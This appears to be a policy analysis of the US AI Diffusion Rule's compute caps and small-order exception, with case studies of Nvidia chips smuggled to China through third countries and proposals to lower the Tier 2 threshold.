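To set the limits for national operators, BIS estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models in each period, then stayed "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind. The limit for late 2025 fits that description. It would have allowed a national operator 100,000 H100s, the same number that Colossus, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, had when it came online in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware.

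CSIS applies the one-generation lag to Tier 2 as a whole, but BIS gave that reasoning only for national operators and did not publish a calculation for the country cap.

Validated end users could have enough chips to train frontier models. With 320,000 H100s, an operator could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than two days at full speed. The guidelines therefore required validated end users to get permission from BIS before using chips outside Tier 1 to train a model subject to the weight controls, or renting chips to a company from outside Tier 1 to train one. Without permission, they could fine-tune an existing model of that size using up to 25% of the operations in its original training. They could also run finished models for customers without restriction.

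According to BIS, the low cap was also meant to encourage companies to meet the conditions for approval. The Carnegie Endowment likewise saw the exemption from the cap as an incentive to adopt American standards. The incentive would have been weak at first, because in the first quarter of 2025 the country cap was higher than the limit for a national operator. By 2027, however, one approved company could have had more than six times as much computing power as all the licensed buyers in its country combined. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described national approval as a way for trusted companies to serve local, governmental and regional customers while guarding against diversion.

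A uniform cap restricted more countries than necessary to protect the American lead in AI, since most Tier 2 countries had no prospect of overtaking the United States. In April 2025 the think tank CNAS (2025) recommended keeping cap-like limits only for countries that might do so, and named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both of which later negotiated chip agreements with Washington. This would have freed countries such as Poland from the cap, but it would also have removed much of the pressure on companies outside the restricted countries to seek approval and accept the security conditions attached to it.

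### Newer chips under a fixed cap

Because BIS set its limits in TPP, a country could buy fewer chips of each new generation.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the default country cap | Chips within a national operator's 2027 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 49,900 | 319,900 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,900 | 140,700 |
| B300, eight-chip server | 54,000 | 14,600 | 93,800 |
| Rubin (preliminary figure) | 140,000 | 5,600 | 36,200 |

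CSIS arrives at nearly the same number of B200s, 21,987. Its figure for the newer chip is lower, about 13,200, because it corresponds to the higher performance that Nvidia originally announced. CSIS assumes that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years and estimates that the cap would cover only about 6,400 of the chips available in 2027. It concludes that the caps would become more restrictive as hardware improved and would limit the computing power available to Tier 2 countries.

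The country cap was set in total processing performance (TPP), so better chips reduced the number a country could import but not the computing power it was allowed. It could import 49,900 H100s or 21,900 B200s, which have the same total TPP and can do about the same amount of work.

However, if the B300's gain is only in 4-bit arithmetic, a developer who trains at 8 or 16 bits would get less useful computing power by filling a cap with B300s than with B200s.

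The limits could also leave a data centre partly empty if it was designed for a set number of chips. If the data centre in the earlier example had been designed for 100,000 B200s, it would have needed 3,600 million TPP. Even a doubled country cap would have allowed only 44% of that, and a national operator could not have filled the building until the last quarter of 2026. With 100,000 B300s, it would have needed 5,400 million TPP, more than any national operator could install in one country before 2028. CSIS warned that some specialised data centres in Malaysia could be left partly empty for this reason.

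The default country cap did shrink relative to the frontier. BIS left it at about 50,000 H100s throughout, but raised the limit for national operators eightfold between early 2025 and 2027 to keep that limit about a year behind the clusters it expected leading developers to need. The national operators' limit would have passed 50,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2025, so by BIS's own estimate the country cap matched a frontier cluster from the first half of 2024. By the end of 2027, all the licensed buyers in a Tier 2 country would together have had no more computing power than a leading developer needed for a single cluster more than three years earlier.

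## The small-order exception of about 1,700 H100s a year

A university or company in a Tier 2 country that wanted a few hundred advanced AI chips would have bought them under License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP), largely avoiding country caps and security reviews. The exception let sellers ship up to 26.9 million TPP to each final buyer per calendar year without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025).

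### Eligible chips and countries

The exception covered chips in category 3A090.a and the servers and circuit boards that contain them. It also covered most products that meet the same performance thresholds but that BIS classifies elsewhere, for example because they include encryption. The list of eligible goods omits one encryption category, 5A002.z, but the statement that buyers had to sign includes it, so BIS may have left it off by mistake.

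Under the small-order exception (LPP), sellers could ship to any country outside Tier 3, provided that neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in Tier 3. The exception was therefore also open to some buyers in Tier 1. For example, an Indian company's subsidiary in Paris failed the headquarters test for the main Tier 1 exception but could buy under LPP.

Another section of the Diffusion Rule conflicted with these terms. It listed the only exceptions that sellers could use for these chips in most D:1 and D:4 countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and LPP was not on the list. The omission was probably a drafting error. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), described the exception as open to all but arms-embargoed countries. *New BIS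 License Type C75* (2025), a notice to companies that file US export records, likewise excluded only Macau and the D:5 countries. Even so, a careful exporter to Saudi Arabia would have wanted BIS to correct the text.

### One allowance for each final owner

The limit of roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs applied to the total that one final buyer received under the exception in a calendar year, from all sellers and in any number of shipments. The White House described the exception as covering "chip orders" up to that size, and outlets including SiliconANGLE (2025) also described it in terms of orders, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that any order below 1,700 chips was exempt.

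Suppose a research institute in Warsaw had ordered 900 H100s from one seller in March and 900 from another in October. Each order was below the limit, but the total was 1,800, so the institute would have needed a licence for 101 of the chips.

The allowance renewed every January, so a company could have received 1,699 H100s in December and another 1,699 a month later. From 2025 through 2027 it could have accumulated 5,097, about a tenth of the country cap, because LPP limited how many chips a buyer received each year, not how many it owned. Chips imported under a licence did not count towards the allowance.

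In the preamble to the Diffusion Rule, BIS defined the final buyer, or "ultimate consignee", as the entity that owns the chips. The binding text of the regulation defines it as "the ultimate parent entity that has ultimate ownership" of them. Purchases by affiliates therefore counted together. A corporate group with subsidiaries in Brazil, India and Malaysia had a single allowance of 1,699 H100s for all three.

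The definition left unclear how to treat two companies owned by the same individual with no parent company above them. It also left unclear whether a government counted as the ultimate parent of public bodies such as its universities and hospitals. If it did, all of them would have had to share 1,699 H100s a year.

Owners headquartered in Tier 1 had more freedom because they could count chips against the allowance of the organisation that would operate them, instead of their own. An American leasing firm that supplied servers to 20 independent hospitals in Tier 2, each running its own machines, could have used 20 allowances, or about 34,000 H100s a year, without a licence.

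A buyer therefore could not raise its limit by splitting its purchases into smaller orders. But the limit applied separately to companies with different ultimate parents, so ten of them could together have imported 16,990 H100s in a year.

### Direct sales only

The exception allowed shipments "directly to a single ultimate consignee" but did not cover transfers within a country. In the regulation's preamble, BIS added that sellers could not use it for sales through distributors. Chips could still pass through an intermediary such as a freight forwarder on the way to the buyer.

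These conditions would have made some ordinary purchases difficult. A dealer in São Paulo with H100 servers in stock would have needed a licence to sell even one to a hospital in the same city, and the sale would have counted against Brazil's cap. The hospital could have avoided this by ordering from a seller abroad that shipped directly to it. A separate exception for manufacturing and storage allowed companies to keep chips in a warehouse, but it did not cover delivering them to a customer who would run them.

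BIS did not explain why it excluded distributors. One likely reason is that a direct sale leaves fewer companies for investigators to trace if the chips go missing.

### Certificates and notices

A sale under the exception involved up to four steps:

1. Before shipping, the seller obtained a signed statement from the buyer. In it, the buyer promised not to pass the chips to prohibited users or uses. It also certified that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP under the exception that year.
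2. If the shipment amounted to 3.2 million TPP or more, the seller notified BIS by email in advance.
3. Within 30 days of shipping, the seller emailed BIS a copy of the buyer's statement.
4. Once the buyer had received its full 26.9 million TPP for the year, it notified BIS.

The seller did not have to wait for an answer because LPP, unlike Notified Advanced Computing, had no objection period. A seller could also avoid the advance notice by keeping each shipment to 202 H100s or fewer, which would have spread a full year's allowance over nine shipments.

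In the preamble, BIS said the buyer would certify that the new purchase would not take it over the limit. But the statement required by the regulation covered only what the buyer had already received. A company that had received 1,600 H100s could have signed it truthfully and then ordered 1,000 more, even though the sale would have broken the rule.

The statement also did not have to include the number of chips, so BIS could not have worked out a buyer's total from the copies it received. Export records would have helped with shipments from the United States, which exporters had to mark with the code C75, but they would not generally have covered chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia.

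The buyer's own notice was not a reliable substitute. A company that bought as many H100s as it could, 1,699, would have ended the year at 26,898,568 TPP, just below 26.9 million. On a literal reading, it would never have had to notify BIS.

The exception required no reports after delivery on where the chips were or who was using them, whereas validated end users had to report on both.

### What the allowance could buy and train

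The White House converted the legal limit into "roughly 1,700" chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* points out. Dividing the limit, 26.9 million TPP, by a chip's TPP gives the number of those chips a buyer could import in a year.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips per buyer per year | Smallest shipment needing advance notice |
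|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,699 | 203 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 747 | 89 |
| B300, eight-chip server | 54,000 | 498 | 60 |
| B300, as announced | 60,000 | 448 | 54 |
| Rubin (preliminary figure) | 140,000 | 192 | 23 |

A full year's allowance would have cost about $42 million at about $25,000 per H100, the price implied by CSIS's estimate for the country cap.

To estimate what those chips could train, assume that a developer runs all of them for 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic and achieves 40% of their rated speed. An H100 performs about 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds:

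1,699 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a twentieth of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. At the same pace, the developer would have needed about 4.7 years to reach 10²⁶. Training in 8-bit arithmetic at the same share of rated speed would have cut that to about 2.4 years.

A year's allowance was still enough to train a capable model. In just under six months, 1,699 H100s could have performed 10²⁵ operations, roughly the total used to train GPT-4. The resulting model would have been behind the frontier in 2025, but not far below what the leading developers had released a year or two earlier.

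A full allowance of B200s would give almost the same result. But if B300s are no faster than B200s at 16-bit precision, 498 of them would perform only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days.

### Why BIS exempted small purchases

BIS did not want to require licences for sales unrelated to frontier AI. In the preamble, it described the exempt quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models" and judged that they posed no significant risk to national security. The White House described typical buyers as universities, medical institutions and research organisations with "clearly innocuous purposes".

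The training estimate supports BIS on the first point, and the margin would have widened over time. The national operators' limit tracked the frontier, and the small-order limit would have fallen from about 1/24 of it in early 2025 to 1/188 in 2027.

The White House also called the exception "an improvement over the status quo". Assuming BIS resolved the conflict in its text, that was true for buyers in countries such as Saudi Arabia, who had needed a licence for these chips since 2023. But for a Polish university, which had not needed a licence before, LPP meant a new certificate and annual limit.

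The White House said the "overwhelming majority of chip orders" were small enough to qualify, but gave no data. BIS did not repeat the claim in its own announcement that day, and the Diffusion Rule contains no count of orders by size. The rule includes an estimate that it would lead to 800 additional filings, but that figure covers all its provisions together.

The claim is plausible, because few hospitals or universities spend $42 million on chips in a year. But it concerns the number of orders, which can differ greatly from the number of chips. If 95 customers each ordered a single eight-chip server and five cloud companies each ordered 10,000 chips, 95% of the orders would be small but would account for only 1.5% of the chips.

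The exception also had conditions besides order size. An order for 500 H100s would not have qualified if the buyer had already received 1,500 that year, or if a distributor was selling them. The White House official who promised relief for orders as large as 2,000 chips overstated the exception if those were H100s for a single buyer.

### Purchases outside the country cap

BIS announced that low-volume orders "do not count against country-level allocations", and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the exception the same way. The rule did not limit how many buyers in one country could use the exception.

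A country's default three-year cap of 790 million TPP was 29.4 times the 26.9 million TPP that one buyer could import each year under the exception. Thirty buyers using their full allowance could therefore have imported more than the cap in one year, and ten could have done so over three years. None of these purchases would have counted against the cap, however many buyers there were.

In most countries, ordinary demand would not have come close to thirty full allowances of H100s, which would have cost about $1.3 billion. Poland's total stock of about 5,000 advanced chips was equivalent to only three allowances. Exempting small orders also protected buyers such as hospitals, which could still buy a server after a large company had used up the national cap.

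If the aim was to prevent frontier training, the gap mattered less than the total suggests, because thirty buyers with 1,699 H100s each would not have had all 51,000 in one cluster. They could have tried to combine their chips, since LPP limited how many each owner could import but not how many could be in one building. Twenty owners that did so would have had about 34,000 H100s and could have performed 10²⁶ operations in 86 days, on the same assumptions as before. But they would have had to finance and run the cluster jointly, and a project of that size would have been hard to hide.

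A smuggler can collect chips from 30 companies and send them in separate shipments to China, where they will be as useful as chips from a single buyer. BIS had justified the limit by what one buyer could train with that many chips, which is a poor guide to how many chips could leave a country through many buyers. Anthropic proposed a lower threshold to address this weakness.

Setting up 30 front companies would have carried some risk. Each company would have needed a different ultimate parent, or the appearance of one, and someone would have had to sign a false statement for a seller that was supposed to know its customers. BIS could then have used the signed document for each company in an investigation. The government had not previously required such a document in countries outside the 2023 controls, such as Malaysia. But BIS would usually have received the documents after the chips had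 shipped, and they would have shown who bought the chips without showing where the chips were.

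## How chips reach China through third countries

Until November 2026, most companies in Singapore and Malaysia could buy advanced AI chips without a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had left both countries out when it extended its controls in 2023, and it never enforced the Diffusion Rule. It was still illegal to sell the chips to a company there with a Chinese parent, or to anyone the seller knew would send them on to China.

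Evidence that chips reached China through third countries comes from court cases, journalism and trade records. Most of it includes a quantity or a price, which can be used to estimate roughly whether each buyer would have stayed under the small-order exception's limit of 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

### The channels

The chips usually reach China through resale. A company outside China buys servers, supposedly for its own data centre, and passes them to brokers with customers in China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, reports in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the chips went through a middleman in every diversion case it knows of. Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips, so vendors there can trade fairly openly. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites interviews that The Information conducted in mid-2024 with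 members of eight smuggling networks. Each network gave evidence of a completed H100 deal worth more than $100 million.

Resale normally requires a false declaration, because manufacturers ask who will use their servers. The intermediary names itself, or another company that looks legitimate, as the final user. The small-order exception also relied on a signed statement from the buyer, so buyers could have lied in the same way.

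Chinese companies can also buy chips through subsidiaries abroad, because sellers do not always know who owns a customer. A subsidiary can rent computing power instead of buying chips. Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese AI company whose Singapore-registered subsidiary signed a rental contract with a Malaysian data centre. When Singapore tightened its scrutiny, the data centre asked the customer to register a company in Malaysia instead.

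Rental differs from the other channels because the chips stay where they are and the arrangement was usually lawful. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, built AI models on rented Nvidia chips and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune (2025). BIS has required licences for larger arrangements of this kind since November 2026. Smuggling estimates exclude rental, so they understate how much American computing power Chinese developers have used.

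### How many chips

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China. The published totals are extrapolations from known cases and from interviews with people in the trade.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk, building on CNAS | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

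CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Its model multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sold in a year. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. CNAS cautioned that its result was a distribution of possible outcomes, not a sum of confirmed cases.

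Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. Its median is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power, or 3% of the world's. Epoch AI combined two separate calculations, giving more weight to the one based on diversion.

The diversion calculation starts from alleged cases that total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters most and is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diverted computing power had been detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gave a range of 10% to 80% for that share in one place and 10% to 60% in another. If the true share were half the assumed one, the estimate from this method would roughly double.

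Epoch AI's resale calculation starts with the number of vendors in China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors for that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added about a fifth for chips that Chinese users import outside the open market.

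The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method gives 700,000. The medians are fairly close, but this is weak evidence that either is accurate, because each method's upper bound is roughly nine or ten times its lower bound. The three published estimates are also not independent, since ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used the CNAS vendor model in its resale calculation.

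Epoch AI also estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, and that their total computing power grew faster, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because smugglers moved to newer chips. The Financial Times reported that after Washington tightened its controls in spring 2025, $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips, including the B200, reached China in three months, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

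Customs records offer a check independent of vendors and indictments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with exporters disguising their shipments, but it isn't proof, since two countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons and not every server contains a controlled chip.

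The quantities that researchers can trace shipment by shipment are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It counted only chips that documents mention explicitly, and considers its figures almost certainly too low.

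### The main cases

Only one of the large cases below has ended in guilty pleas. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling and unlawful export on 10 October 2025. According to the Department of Justice, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Covering Katy, a local news site, reported that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth reached China. Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and sent them through Singapore and Malaysia with false shipping documents.

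The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that, at the defendants' direction, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. It also alleges that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The defendants are presumed innocent.

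Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the largest buyer under suspicion. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, since its founding in 2023. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 may have gone to China or been somewhere Nvidia did not look, and Epoch AI models the share diverted as anywhere from none to all of them.

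Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role, and the government barred her from returning to Singapore. Investigations into the company and six other people continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful".

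On 8 December 2026 prosecutors connected the two largest cases. They added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro indictment and alleged that the conspirators had diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Viviani (2026) reports in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* that Shao owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate in April, so its list may count some chips twice.

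The table adds the smaller cases, with chip counts from Epoch AI. It lists the Singapore fraud case under two names, with $140 million and $250 million worth of H100s, which add up to the $390 million usually given for the case.

| Case | Period or date | Countries | Size | Legal status | One buyer's yearly total against 26.9 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | October 2024 to May 2025 | US, Singapore, Malaysia | At least $160 million, including attempts; 1,776 chips believed to have reached China | Guilty pleas, October 2025 | Unclear |
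| Super Micro servers | 2024 to 2025 | US, Taiwan, Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion; about 141,000 H100-equivalents | Allegation: charges in March and December 2026 | Far above |
| Megaspeed | 2023 to 2025 | Singapore, Malaysia | At least 136,000 chips imported; 50,000 not located | Allegation: criminal investigation | Far above |
| Singapore server fraud | Charges in 2025 | Singapore | $390 million; about 15,600 H100s | Allegation: fraud charges | Above |
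| Greg Lui | Arrest in October 2026 | US, Malaysia, Singapore | More than $300 million | Allegation: indictment | Unclear |
| "GPU partnership" | March 2026 | US | $170 million | Allegation: federal case | Unclear |
| ALX Solutions | Charges in 2025 | US | About 1,600 H100-equivalents | Allegation: federal case | Below |
| Janford Realtor | Charges in 2025 | US | 400 A100s, or 126 H100-equivalents | Federal case | Below |

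The entry for Greg Lui, who owns a California technology company, draws on the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), in which an FBI official alleges that Lui sold to the Chinese government. The route comes from Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026), and the $170 million case comes from BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

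### Would the threshold have mattered?

Nearly all the computing power in the known cases went through buyers whose purchases far exceeded the limit. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case bought the equivalent of 83 annual allowances in two years. If the mix of chips was similar across its servers, the $510 million worth that allegedly went to China in a few weeks amounted to about 17 allowances. In Epoch AI's full list, the entries clearly below 1,699 H100-equivalents make up less than 1% of the total.

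Under the Diffusion Rule, these large buyers would therefore have needed a licence or advance approval even at the existing threshold, so lowering it would not have affected them if they had bought in the same way. The country cap would have been a bigger obstacle. The Super Micro purchases were nearly three times what BIS would by default have licensed to one Tier 2 country over three years, so the alleged scheme could not have continued at that scale through ordinary licences.

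Megaspeed might not have qualified for the small-order exception. C4ADS describes a network of owners who may have ties to China. If the company's ultimate parent was Chinese, the 2023 rules already required a licence for every advanced chip it bought, regardless of quantity. In that case, BIS and the sellers lacked reliable knowledge of who owned the company.

It is uncertain whether three of the cases broke the limit. Hao Global's 1,776 chips slightly exceed one allowance, but the exports spanned two calendar years, and Hsu originally bought the chips inside the United States, where no export limit applied. At about $25,000 per H100, Lui's alleged sales would equal about seven allowances and the "GPU partnership" about four. Whether they broke the limit depends on how many foreign buyers stood between the seller and China, and the public accounts do not give that number.

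Smugglers may have a use for small orders. In 2024 and 2025 they had no reason to stay below 1,700 chips, because no such limit was in force. If it had been, the people behind the Super Micro purchases could have tried to divide them among about 42 companies a year, each with its own allowance. No case shows whether a network could set up that many convincing buyers. Inside China, the chips already trade in smaller lots. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

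Large orders can also trigger inspections, which gives a careful smuggler a reason to buy in smaller quantities even without a legal limit. Epoch AI cites a $120 million order for 2,400 chips that was big enough for Nvidia staff to inspect.

Some smuggled shipments are too small for any practical threshold to affect. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced were worth an average of $268,000, roughly the price of one server with eight to ten H100s. Together, they would have used about a third of one buyer's annual allowance. BIS could have reviewed each shipment only by requiring a licence for almost every server.

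The largest gap in the evidence is undetected smuggling. A $2.5 billion scheme is probably easier to notice than shipments of a few servers at a time, so the known cases may overstate the importance of large buyers. If so, the total smuggled may be smaller than Epoch AI's median estimate, and a larger share of it would have fitted under the threshold.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia used to claim there was "no evidence of chip diversion", as Tom's Hardware noted. In a prepared statement for a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips. By the end of the 11-hour session, he had accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who took part. Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips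 Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made, according to the Republican majority's summary, which is also reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said this happens further down the supply chain, after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer manufacturers and they have sold servers to data centres. He said the final users are "not my customers", which makes them hard for Nvidia to identify. He testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

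Huang's account fits the Super Micro case, where the alleged deception took place between a server manufacturer and its customer. It fits the Megaspeed case less well, because Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's equipment and, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI, was one of its direct suppliers.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own block list in June 2025, and points out that the government had not ordered it to. It has also developed software called Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of chips after they are sold. The software could reveal missing chips sooner than a site visit would, but Huang acknowledged that some customers and countries might refuse it.

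### What BIS can check

A licence requirement stops a smuggler only if officials can recognise a false application or later discover that the chips are missing. The two largest cases give some idea of how well BIS can do this.

BIS opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request and that no charges against Megaspeed had been reported by 11 November 2026, more than a year after the inspection.

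In the meantime, BIS could have restricted sales to Megaspeed without a general licence requirement. It can add a company to its Entity List, a public list of restricted buyers, or send a supplier an "is informed" letter telling it that sales to a named customer need a licence. Nvidia maintains that BIS did neither. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting the company sooner, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has asked for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 2025, Gioino reports. Both tools depend on BIS suspecting a particular buyer, whereas a threshold would have required a company of Megaspeed's size to apply even if no one suspected it.

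The Super Micro case shows how an inspection can fail. The Department of Justice alleges that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas before the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, when the real servers had already gone to China. They allegedly later reused some of the replicas to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. Investigators eventually obtained surveillance footage of the preparations. BIS had also placed a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company, but Epoch AI notes that the indictment came long after the hold.

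Inspectors also depend on the host government. BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received, and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025).

Under the second Trump administration, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations by mid-November 2026. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice also report an eighteen-fold rise in penalties compared with the Biden administration, though that figure covers all export-control cases. Their statement omits BIS's budget and its numbers of inspectors, officers in Southeast Asia and annual end-use checks. Those figures would better show whether BIS could handle more licence applications. Inspections can take considerable physical work, and one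 described in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) involved 2,107 servers.

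## The proposals to lower the Tier 2 threshold

In spring 2025, while BIS was collecting public comments on the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic asked for a lower limit on small orders, and Reuters reported that officials were considering one. A think tank researcher drafted a detailed third version. None took effect, because BIS abandoned the rule in May.

### Anthropic's recommendation

Anthropic sent its comment on 29 April 2025, sixteen days before exporters had to start complying. Most of the comment defends the rule. In one of three recommendations near the end, Anthropic asked the administration to "closely examine and reduce" the 1,700-H100 threshold for Tier 2 countries.

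It did not propose a new threshold. It said that finding the best one would require a thorough analysis, weighing the prevention of smuggling against the needs of ordinary trade, and proposed that the End-User Review Committee decide. The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy are represented on this committee, which also approves validated end users.

Anthropic argued that an order worth about $40 million could go ahead without review and without counting against the country cap. It accepted that the threshold served "legitimate commercial purposes" but believed it also created a smuggling risk.

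Anthropic described the threshold as a limit on orders. McKay, in *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls with Key Recommendations*, warned that buyers could make several purchases just below it. Since the rule limited each buyer's total for the year, this would have worked only if buyers used several companies with different owners.

The smuggling cases in Anthropic's comment give little support to lowering the threshold. The comment cited a $390 million server fraud in Singapore and networks whose deals exceeded $100 million, all far above $40 million. These cases support requiring licences for large purchases, which the rule already did. Anthropic's remark that Chinese firms were quickly setting up shell companies in third countries is more relevant, since anyone exploiting a per-buyer limit would need such companies.

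Anthropic also asked for more money, analysts and monitoring tools for BIS's enforcement work. BIS would receive more licence applications under a lower threshold, so the success of that proposal depends on the extra resources. Anthropic urged BIS to keep the rule in force during any revision because it expected Chinese buyers to stockpile chips during a pause.

### The figures of 500 and 200

In *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules*, Freifeld reported for Reuters that the administration was considering a cutoff of 500 H100s. The Taipei Times (2025) carried the report on 30 April, the day after Anthropic's comment. The figure came from one unnamed source, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to comment.

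Three sources told Freifeld that officials might also replace the tiers with a worldwide licensing system involving agreements between governments. A 500-chip cutoff might then have applied to German buyers as well as Polish ones, which would have been a much bigger change than lowering the limit for Tier 2. Freifeld does not specify whether the cutoff would have applied this way or explain why it was set at 500.

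Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* reports that some former officials suggested a similar figure, proposing either stronger checks on customers or a smaller licence-free order, "say 500". *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, mentions the more drastic option of removing the exceptions for low volumes altogether.

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a detailed version with draft regulatory text in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. It would have limited buyers located or headquartered in certain Tier 2 countries to 3.2 million TPP a year, or about 200 H100s. These were the countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which had faced controls since 2023, plus India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Burga added the last six because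 modelling suggested they might be hotspots for diversion. Poland would have kept the limit of 1,700 H100s.

A buyer in one of the listed countries could still have imported the full 26.9 million TPP if the chips had a "High Security" certificate. To get one, a manufacturer would have to show that a chip model had a tamper-resistant feature that either let BIS check regularly that the chip had not moved to a prohibited country or made the chip much less useful if someone misused it. BIS would certify each model once and would not need to review each shipment.

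Burga wanted to give Nvidia and its competitors a commercial reason to build such features. The plan also limits the damage if the features fail, because certification would only restore the Diffusion Rule's existing limit. A buyer who defeated the security could import no more than that limit allowed.

### Other commenters and commercial interests

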